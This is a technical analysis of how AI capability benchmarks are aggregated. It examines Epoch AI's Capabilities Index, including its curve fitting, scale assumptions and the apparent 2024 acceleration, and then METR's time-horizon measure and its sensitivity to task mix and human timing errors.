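The missing correction for guessing affects even WinoGrande, the benchmark that sets the scale. Each question has two options, so random guessing scores 50% on average, which is also the score the fitted curve predicts for a model with an ability of zero. Choosing another benchmark to set the scale changed the results little, but that check can't reveal the problem, because scores on all the other benchmarks aren't corrected for guessing either.

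The fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of new tests, on which most scores are still low. An invented example shows why. Two models with abilities of 2.0 and 2.5 take a new test with 100 questions, and the first scores 2%. The table shows what the equation implies for three possible scores of the second model.

| Second model's score | Slope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 4.1 |
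| 7% | 2.6 | 3.5 |

If the model's true score is 5%, two lucky answers lower the estimated difficulty by 0.6, about a year of frontier progress, while two unlucky answers raise it by 2.6, almost five years. Equal errors in the score therefore don't cancel, and on average they make the test look too hard. A real fit uses more models, and the penalty restrains extreme values, so its errors should be smaller. The estimates also improve once some models score in the middle of the range. But because Ho and colleagues estimate all the parameters together, revising one test's difficulty can change the estimated abilities of models whose scores haven't changed.

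The penalty also affects slopes. Because it grows with the square of the slope, it shrinks steep slopes more than shallow ones and pulls them closer together. The effect is strongest for tests with few scores, where there is less data to offset the penalty. As a rough calculation, suppose a test has a true slope of 2, only the slope can vary, and the penalty is 0.1 times its square. If the models are spread evenly within 0.4 units of the test's difficulty, the estimated slope is 0.4 with five models and 1.4 with fifty. The shrinkage may be weaker in the real fit, where everything else can adjust too. A slope that is too low makes growth look too fast, and the newest tests usually have the fewest scores, so the penalty by itself would tend to exaggerate the most recent progress.

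The early data also contain a good example of a weak changeover. Besides GSM8K, they cover OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems. Only five models in these data have scores on both:

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% |

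All five models are near the top of one curve and the bottom of the other. These scores alone are not enough to estimate confidently how far apart the two tests are in difficulty. The index can still place them because other benchmarks fall between them, which is a good reason to keep intermediate tests in the fit even after the best models score near the maximum on them.

### What Epoch AI has changed since

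The index has grown. It began with 39 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* still gave 41 in June 2026. By December, Epoch AI listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models. (Anthropic also calculates a version of its own, which adds internal benchmarks to the same method, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.)

Before fitting, Epoch AI now corrects scores for guessing and, where it knows a test's error rate, for the lower ceiling those errors cause. This removes the WinoGrande problem but means tests are now treated unevenly. If nobody has audited a test, points lost to wrong answer keys still show up in the fit as lower ability, a shallow slope or noise.

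In November 2026, Epoch AI also replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which returns a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the switch. The new model keeps the same S-curve but changes several other parts of the method.

Epoch AI used to set the scale with WinoGrande. It now makes the benchmark difficulties add up to zero and gives the slopes a geometric mean of 1, then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart on the older scale, so one old unit equals roughly 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

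A shared prior on the slopes replaces the fixed penalty. It still pulls the slopes together, but the data help determine how strongly. It works with ratios, so a slope twice the typical value and a slope half the typical value count as equally unusual, whereas the old penalty favoured small slopes.

The treatment of noise has changed the most. Least squares treats a miss of five points the same way anywhere on the curve. The new model expects less scatter near the ends:

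standard deviation = 2s·√(p(1 − p))

where p is the expected score and s is the test's scatter at a score of 50%. That is more realistic, but it gives the ends more influence. Under least squares, a score at 95% has about 4% of the weight of a score at 50% in estimating a model's ability. With the new formula it has roughly a fifth.

Epoch AI lowers perfect scores to 99.9%, and this limit therefore matters more than it would under least squares. The new statistical model describes scores with a beta distribution, in which a score affects the estimate through its logit. The logit is 6.9 at 99.9% and 4.6 at 99%, so the choice of limit can change an AI model's estimated ability even though the two limits are less than a percentage point apart. Tim H (2026) reported this weakness in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within two weeks of the switch. The effect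 is limited because Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so no estimate rests on perfect scores alone.

The new intervals also can't show how much the results would change under a different curve, because every set of plausible values assumes the logistic curve.

### A straight ramp fits as well

The ramp that Ho and colleagues tried in place of the S-curve has the equation

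score = a(C − D), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here D marks the ability at which scores leave zero, instead of the midpoint. In tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits nine tenths of the data and predicts the rest, the two did about equally well:

| Curve | R² | Mean squared error | AIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.864 | 0.0098 | −6,490 |
| Ramp | 0.868 | 0.0095 | −6,472 |

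The ramp has the better R² and the sigmoid has the better AIC. Both curves have the same number of parameters, so the two measures would agree if they used the same errors. The AIC therefore probably comes from the fit to all the data, and the R² from the held-out scores. If so, the typical error is about 7 points on scores used in the fit and 10 on held-out scores. The differences between the curves are tiny compared with either figure, so these data give no good reason to prefer one.

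But the two curves give different distances. In the next table, both are equally steep at the midpoint, with the sigmoid's slope set to 1.

| Rise in score | Gain in ability, sigmoid | Gain in ability, ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.65 | 0.16 |

A rise in score from 95% to 99% implies four times as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 60% on the sigmoid, but less than half as large a gain on the ramp. At a score of 100%, the ramp gives only a lower bound on ability.

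With many overlapping tests, most of the error from assuming the wrong curve evens out. Suppose scores follow the sigmoid, ability grows by one unit a year, and the tests' midpoints are four units apart. An analyst who assumes the ramp estimates each model's ability from the test on which it scores closest to 50%. Four years of steady progress then appear as gains of 0.92, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.92, and the pattern repeats with each new test. The average is 0.76 a year instead of 1, but the unit is arbitrary, so the long-run trend is still right, with yearly gains about 20% above or below the average.

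That reassurance depends on the tests staying equally far apart. If the spacing changes to two units, each yearly gain is measured as 0.92, and steady progress appears to speed up by a fifth. The number of benchmarks in the index has grown considerably, so their spacing has probably not stayed constant.

### Why equal steps need a shared shape

The ramp and the sigmoid at least predict different scores. Other changes of scale predict exactly the same ones. Let S be e^C and K be e^D. The fitted equation becomes

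score = S^a / (S^a + K^a)

Every predicted score is the same as before, so no benchmark result could ever favour one version over the other. But the distances are different:

| Model | C | S |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 14.2 |

The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the step before it when measured by C, but almost twice as large when measured by S. The frontier rises by a steady 0.55 units a year in C, which is equivalent to exponential growth of 73% a year in S.

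The index assumes that every test has the same curve on the scale C, apart from shifting and stretching. Almost any other scale would bend the curves of easy and hard tests differently, so this assumption fixes the intervals on C, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit. If each test could instead have its own rising curve, any rescaling that kept the models in order would fit the data equally well. The data could then show that GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-4, but not which gap is bigger.

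Real tests don't all follow the same S-curve, even after correcting for floors and ceilings. Tests that need many correct steps tend to follow a lopsided curve closer to the Gompertz than the logistic. This would rarely be visible in the index's data for a single test, because a logistic and a Gompertz curve with the same midpoint and the same slope there never differ by more than 7 points, which is about the size of a typical fitting error.

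Epoch AI nevertheless treats the scale as linear. According to its *FAQ*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. The *FAQ* doesn't extend this linearity to other quantities. When the index came out, for instance, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

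Within a single test, equal gains on the index have a definite meaning, because ten points multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor wherever the model starts. With the slopes that Epoch AI gives, that factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI. But a model at 100 points would score practically zero on ARC-AGI, so comparing a gain at 100 with a gain at 140 requires a chain of other tests. That comparison depends on the assumption that the tests' curves all have the same shape.

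The best evidence for treating the index as linear is that its trends are so regular. Ho and colleagues fitted the index without using dates or computing power, yet frontier ability rises almost in a straight line over time, and ability grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If the scale's intervals were badly distorted, these trends would probably have more visible kinks. However, a smooth line could also result from test-makers spacing their tests to suit the models of the day, and an analyst who takes straightness as proof of a good scale can no longer use that scale to detect a change in the pace of progress.

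The index is therefore much more reliable for showing that one model is well ahead of another than for comparing the sizes of two such leads. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both gaps are far too large for a wrong curve to have produced them. But the later gap may not really be a fifth larger than the earlier one, because a wrong curve and more closely spaced tests could produce a difference of that size on their own.

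## The acceleration of 2024 in the Epoch index

The average rate of 0.55 units a year combines a slower period and a faster one. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line for frontier models that could change slope once, the best fit changed in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. When they included the sparse scores from before 2023, the same procedure gave a factor of about 1.7 and a change in mid-2024.

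The procedure fits two connected straight lines to the models that set a record at release, and it also estimates the date of the bend between them. Ho and colleagues count an acceleration as detected if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. The second line was 1.95 times as steep, so they detected no acceleration by that rule, though the difference between 1.95 and 2 means little.

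### False alarms

Ho and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic data. They simulated models whose ability rises steadily until a certain date and then faster, and benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the original rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and counted only scores between 5% and 95%. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the procedure detected a doubling of the rate of improvement within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

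The procedure also found accelerations in steady data 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if it detected every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that an acceleration had occurred by only 2.6 at the average false-alarm rate.

Short final pieces probably cause a large share of the false alarms. If four record-setting models are spread evenly over three months, each with a typical error of 0.05 units, the slope of a line through them has a standard error of 0.27 units a year, half the long-run rate. If the same four models are spread over a full year, the standard error falls to 0.07. The real series continues for about a year and a half after April 2024, so its risk of a false alarm is probably towards the lower end of the range.

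These experiments test how the procedure handles noise. The synthetic benchmarks get harder at a steady rate and have no built-in tendency to become steeper over time, so the false-alarm rate does not account for the effects of any change in the nature of real benchmarks in 2024.

### How firm the bend is

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the rescaled index with 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend in the trend line, and 8 April 2024 fit best, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Refitting the line to random resamples of the models gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the factor by which growth increased and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

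The Akaike criterion favours the bent line over a straight one by 13.5 to 1. Correcting for the small sample of 17 points reduces that ratio to about 4 to 1.

Most of this doubt comes from the three models that begin the series in the winter of 2021–22: Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG. Their index values have uncertainty intervals roughly 30 points wide. If the series starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 instead, 14 data points remain, and the best-fitting line bends in mid-March 2024, when growth rises from about 4 to 16 index points a year. A straight line fits these data far worse. The index therefore gives good evidence of a bend in early 2024, but the estimate of "almost twice as fast" depends heavily on where the series begins.

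### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in the index and three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual mathematics questions, and another built from WeirdML.

It fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
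- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that steepen gradually: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the index, it used expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the later ones, then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the prediction error over the following six months.

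The index, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three measures, the two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the gradually steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so the results don't establish whether progress changed pace suddenly or had been speeding up all along. The separate lines also had an advantage because they used each later model's type as well as its date, while the other curves used only the date.

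Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases could explain the result. Suppose the best model that developers could release improves by one point a month. If they release one model a year, the best available model is on average six months old and six points behind what they could release. If they switch to monthly releases, it is on average only half a point behind. A chart of the best available model would therefore gain an extra 5.5 points during the switch, even though the underlying rate of progress stayed the same.

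Daily interpolation avoids this by drawing a straight line between successive records and taking a value for each day. The line rises by one point a month under either schedule, and each month gets equal weight however many models came out in it. The precaution is sensible because the index went almost a year without a new record after GPT-4, then had 13 from reasoning models alone in the 21 months from September 2024. A smaller bias remains because more releases give more chances of a lucky record, but the broad conclusions also held when Epoch AI used only the main numbered releases of three developers.

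WeirdML was the exception. After Epoch AI corrected each task's scores for floor and ceiling, a single straight line predicted the results best.

### Why the bend comes before the reasoning models

A bend in April 2024 is five months too early for reasoning models to have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date also ends in August, before the first reasoning model came out.

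The shape of the fitted line can explain much of this, because its two pieces have to meet and so it can't jump. In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was already almost 5 points above the other one. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if they are extended backwards. A single connected line would therefore approximate a jump in September 2024 by bending several months earlier.

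Two DeepSeek models provide good evidence that the jump itself is real. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which adds reasoning training to the same underlying model, less than four weeks later. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. That gap equals about a year of progress at the older rate, and a change in the mix of models over time cannot explain it.

But reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration, because progress among non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too. Their best score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. The small gain in the first year depends on a very uncertain estimate, since GPT-4's score of 126.2 has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 121.9. Starting from that version, growth up to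 Claude 3 Opus would be 6.4 points a year, and growth in the following year would still be about 1.7 times as fast.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the division into two kinds of model isn't clean. Around the same time, developers also began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Some later models on the "other" line may have benefited from the same changes in training.

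### Steeper tests as a rival explanation

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis suggests that the acceleration may come from the benchmarks. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have estimated slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of older ones, or about twice without the penalty that holds down large slopes in the fit. Many of the newer tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models.

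The set of benchmarks changed a great deal. Of the 39 that Ho and colleagues list, 22 date from 2024 or later and only one from 2023. The newer tests are mostly harder, and they largely determine the scale above GPT-4's level. The division isn't perfect, since the older group includes two mathematics tests and the newer one includes creative writing, video and geography.

Steeper tests bend the line only if the fit misestimates their slopes, which the penalty could cause it to do. If newer tests are actually twice as steep as older ones but the penalised fit estimates them as only 1.5 times as steep, it overstates growth measured on the newer tests by a factor of 2/1.5, or 1.33. Dividing the measured factor of 1.95 by this leaves 1.46. This calculation is rough because abilities and slopes adjust together in the real fit, and slopes estimated without a penalty are noisier. It suggests the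 penalty could account for a good part of the bend but probably not all of it.

Lewis's main argument is that a change in what the tests measure can exaggerate an acceleration. In a simplified example, ability consists of two skills, knowledge and reasoning, which both grow by one unit a year until 2024. Reasoning then grows by two units a year, while knowledge still grows by one. Older tests, which depend equally on both skills, would show annual growth rising from 1 to 1.5 units. Newer tests, which depend only on reasoning, would show it rising from 1 to 2. An index that moves from the older tests to the newer ones would show growth in general ability doubling, although growth in the original mix of skills rose by only 50%.

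In this example, something did accelerate, and the index only makes the acceleration look broader than it was. A bend in the index is harder to produce when no skill speeds up. Suppose reasoning had always grown by two units a year and knowledge by one. Growth would then be 1.5 units a year on the older tests and 2 on the newer ones. But any two successive models that took both kinds of test would also be 1.33 times as far apart on the newer ones. The fit would therefore give those tests a slope 1.33 times as steep, and the line would stay straight.

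Newer tests should therefore have higher slopes if the index corrected for the change successfully. Lewis concedes this and calls the evidence far from conclusive. A simpler possible explanation for the low slopes on older tests is that most of the scores come from recent models, which are near the ceiling of those tests, where a slope is hard to estimate. Lewis adds that the cut-off at the start of 2024 is arbitrary and that the averages ignore how often each benchmark is used.

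### WeirdML as a control

WeirdML fits Lewis's explanation well. It uses the same tasks throughout, so no changeover could bend its trend line, and the line shows no bend. Lewis also points to its shallow slope, but that matters less, because a doubling of a shallow slope would still appear in the data, though noise would make it harder to see.

The mathematics index may be an intermediate case. Lewis identifies MATH Level 5 as its only test from before 2024, and that test's slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the newer tests. The bend in the mathematics index also looks smaller than the one in the main index, as expected if changes in slope cause the bend. Lewis admits that this may be wishful thinking.

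Epoch AI suggests instead that progress on WeirdML may not have sped up, because developers haven't directed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of task, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no access to outside tools. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, which makes a bend difficult to detect even if there was one.

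One result from Ho and colleagues is slight evidence against the idea that developers' choice of targets matters so much. They estimated abilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report in their own publications and from benchmarks those developers don't report, such as WeirdML. The estimates from reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, about 3 points on the current index, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. However, they compared average levels, not growth, and a developer can train for programming in general without reporting a particular programming test.

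Both explanations predict a straight line for WeirdML, so its results can't help distinguish between them. Even if the predictions differed, a single test with few early data points would be weak evidence.

### Developers who crossed the same level later

A better check is to compare leaders with followers, as in the constructed example. The frontier was at about 127 points in April 2024, so if the scale is stretched above that level, developers that reach it later should also seem to speed up when they cross it. The table, based on Epoch AI's data from September 2026, shows three developers that reached that level a few months after the leaders.

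| Developer | First model in the data | First model above 127 | Best model by August 2026 | Points a year before crossing | Points a year after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | LLaMA-65B (109.7) | Llama 3.1-405B (129.0) | Muse Spark 1.2 (155.2) | 14 | 13 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral 7B (111.8) | Mistral Large 2 (127.5) | Mistral Medium 3.5 (142.5) | 19 | 9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-14B (112.6) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.1) | Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) | 17 | 15 |

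None of the three sped up. If a stretched scale above 127 explained the whole bend, their real progress would have had to slow to about half its earlier rate or less just as they crossed that level.

That is possible, because developers who start late can grow quickly at first by copying known methods and training larger models, before this growth runs out. The early index values are also uncertain. For the same reasons, the table isn't evidence against a real acceleration from reasoning models, because catch-up growth could hide that too. The table does make it less likely that the acceleration comes only from a stretching of the scale. It has little bearing on Lewis's argument about the mix of skills, because the newer tests would favour reasoning models from any developer.

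### How to separate the two explanations

A simulation could show how large a false bend the benchmarks can produce. It would use models whose ability grows at a constant rate and benchmarks whose slopes rise by a factor of 1.5 to 2, with the same pattern of missing scores as in the real data. Running the index and the bend-finding procedure on many such simulated datasets would give a range of false acceleration factors. If these rarely exceeded 1.2, rising slopes could be ruled out as the main cause of the historical bend, but if they often reached 1.9, the bend would be no evidence of acceleration. Fitting the real data without the penalty would be a quicker check on one part of the problem. Lewis ran that fit but reports only what happened to the slopes.

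The simulation wouldn't show whether a real acceleration was general or confined to reasoning. Analysts would need separate indices for different skills, each built from a fixed set of tests that covers models from before and after 2024. If the indices for factual recall, reading and image recognition steepen along with those for mathematics and coding, the acceleration was general. If only the mathematics and coding indices steepen, it was real but confined to reasoning. If only the combined index steepens, the changeover between tests caused the apparent acceleration.

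Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model's scores can differ between them. In September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. But long reasoning helps in all three areas, so these indices don't allow the most important comparison here, which is with areas where it helps less.

Lewis chose not to refit the index on subsets of benchmarks, reasoning that thinner data could hide a real bend. An analyst could address this problem by refitting the index without the reasoning-heavy tests, refitting it without an equal number of randomly chosen tests, and comparing the results. Ho and colleagues used similar random selections to check the average rate. If the bend disappears without the reasoning-heavy tests but usually survives the random removals, it depends on those tests and not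 on the amount of data.

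## METR's time horizon, a scale built from task sets of different kinds

The Epoch index infers a test's difficulty from models' scores on it. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, assuming that longer tasks are harder. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but METR's tasks come from three separate sets, so its trend line also combines results from different sources.

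### From human times to a horizon

Version 1.1 of the suite, which METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, made up of 66 very short software actions from SWAA, 157 longer tasks from HCAST, and 5 machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals with about five years' experience on average as they attempt the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable times and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

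Each model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits one curve per model:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-curve of the Epoch index, except that a measured quantity, ln t, replaces the estimated difficulty, and each model, rather than each test, has its own slope. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) adds that it gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

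Horizons at other success rates come from the same curve. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve gives the model a 60% chance of success on a 6-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour one. Because two numbers determine the whole curve, the horizons aren't independent measurements. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that improving on tasks that a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon.

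A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon estimate depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

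Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that this variation among tasks of equal length makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty. This may overstate the error, since METR fits its curve to the pooled results on easy and hard tasks, so the variation already flattens the curve. Moss expects the correction to shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole line without changing its slope much.

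### Why the logarithm of the horizon follows the score

If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of a model's time horizon shifts its success curve one doubling to the right and adds the same share of tasks to those it completes, whatever the starting horizon. METR's tasks range from about 1 second to just under 30 hours, or almost 17 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon should add about 100/17, or 6 percentage points, to the share of tasks a model completes. METR's results show about the same rate.

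Exponential growth in the horizon and linear growth in the score are therefore almost the same finding, but progress can look very different depending on the units. The horizon rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6. That gain of about 7 hours was larger than the entire gain from the first computer programs to Opus 4.5, but it was 1.3 doublings, or about 8 points of score.

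The real tasks aren't quite evenly spaced. The 82 tasks of up to four minutes make up 36% of the suite and cover about 8 doublings, or 4.5 points per doubling. The other 146 tasks give 7.3 points per doubling. If horizons grew at a constant exponential rate, the raw score would rise about 1.6 times as fast once models passed the four-minute tasks.

### Where the short tasks give way to longer ones

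The score does start rising faster at around 25%, close to the point where models have finished most of the SWAA tasks. But uneven spacing can't fully explain this, because the horizon's growth has sped up too, and the fitted curve already accounts for task lengths. With the original suite of 170 tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards, 165 days from 2023 and 109 days (3.6 months) from 2024.

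Lewis's doubt about steeper tests also applies here, because an HCAST task resembles a chain of small actions that must all succeed. If one model gets 95% of such actions right and another gets 98%, the gap between them on single actions is 0.95 logits. On a task with 30 actions, they would score 21% and 55%, a gap of 1.5 logits. HCAST would then separate the two models about one and a half times as sharply as SWAA.

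METR's method fits one curve to both sets, so the slope is a compromise that is too shallow for HCAST. Such a curve tends to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, as METR found when it corrected an error that had slightly flattened all its curves. That would steepen the trend as models moved from SWAA into HCAST. The bend in METR's trend comes at about the same time as the one in the Epoch index, so if the tests produced both bends, the two series don't corroborate each other.

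An odd result for Opus 4.6 seems to support this argument. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. An invented model with results at only two task lengths shows how that can happen:

| Success at 1 minute | Success at 4 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 70% | 18 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99.9% | 70% | 9 hours | 2.5 hours |

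The second row describes a better model, but its curve falls further between 1 minute and 4 hours, so it is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

However, any model that occasionally fails easy tasks will produce the oddity, even with only one kind of task, because the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100%. METR also tried a ceiling of 99.5%, which lowers the Opus 4.6 horizon only to about 11 hours. The model's success rate on tasks of up to four minutes was 98%, so a lower ceiling might explain more of the oddity.

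A more direct check suggests that SWAA isn't the main cause of the distortion, since dropping all its tasks changes the horizons by less than 10%, or about a seventh of a doubling. If mixing SWAA and HCAST had inflated the Opus 4.6 estimate by a third, removing SWAA should have brought it close to 9 hours. The check reveals little about the earliest models, whose horizons anchor the slow part of the trend, because they can do hardly anything except SWAA tasks. Giving each task its own slope would test the argument properly, but METR lists this among the changes it hasn't yet tried.

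### When a tenfold rise is easy

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could rise but not fall, and used the same curve for all the systems. In a second version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can differ from what its length and family would predict.

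Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose in close to a straight line outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises and look equal on METR's chart.

When difficulty rises slowly over a range of task lengths, steady gains in ability can make the time horizon grow suddenly faster. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit each time task length doubles, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by one unit in total. If models gain one unit of ability every six months, their true horizon doubles every six months until it reaches 2 minutes. It then climbs to 30 minutes, almost four doublings, in the next six months, and after that it doubles every six months again.

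Both spline versions predicted held-out task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the splines comes from pooling the systems.

Horizons in the flat region are also unstable, because a small change in a model's success rate moves the 50% point a long way. When METR ran GPT-4o on the original tasks with different testing software, the model's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes.

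The flat region probably didn't cause the bend in METR's published line, though. The second spline version also estimates each system's ability directly, in its own units. After stretching and shifting, these estimates match METR's horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale (R² of 0.996), better than the spline's own horizons do. METR's straight line runs through the flat region, so it doesn't show the burst. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that what METR's method reports as task length may be a measure of ability. That makes the published line a better guide to the pace of progress than to how long a task GPT-4 could do. But their ability estimates assume a single slope for all tasks, so they would contain the same distortion if HCAST really is steeper than SWAA.

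### How far the human times can be trusted

The scale measures tasks by how long they take humans, and these times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

A constant proportional error in the human times doesn't change the growth rate. If every recorded time were double the true one, every horizon would also be double its true length, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in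 either direction.

Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for and that could alter the doubling time. The recorded times would then understate how long a typical professional needs, especially on longer tasks. Suppose they are right at 1 minute and half the true value at 16 hours. A rise between those points would be 11 doublings instead of the recorded 10, so the true doubling time would be 9% shorter. If the same bias built up entirely between 1 and 16 hours, it would turn 4 recorded doublings into 5 and shorten the recent doubling time by a fifth. The bias would therefore affect the long-run trend much less than the recent one.

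Random errors in the recorded task times could bias the latest part of the trend the other way. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too high by chance. METR estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the times, measuring the change in horizons, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly 25 to 40% but hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the extrapolation is very uncertain. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

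### A larger suite with a faster trend

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with version 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human timings for only 5 of those. The additions made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

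The change of tasks also tilted the trend:

| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The gap between the second GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew from 4 doublings to almost 6, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the change in testing software explains only a small part of the difference. The new doubling times lie within the old intervals, but those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same.

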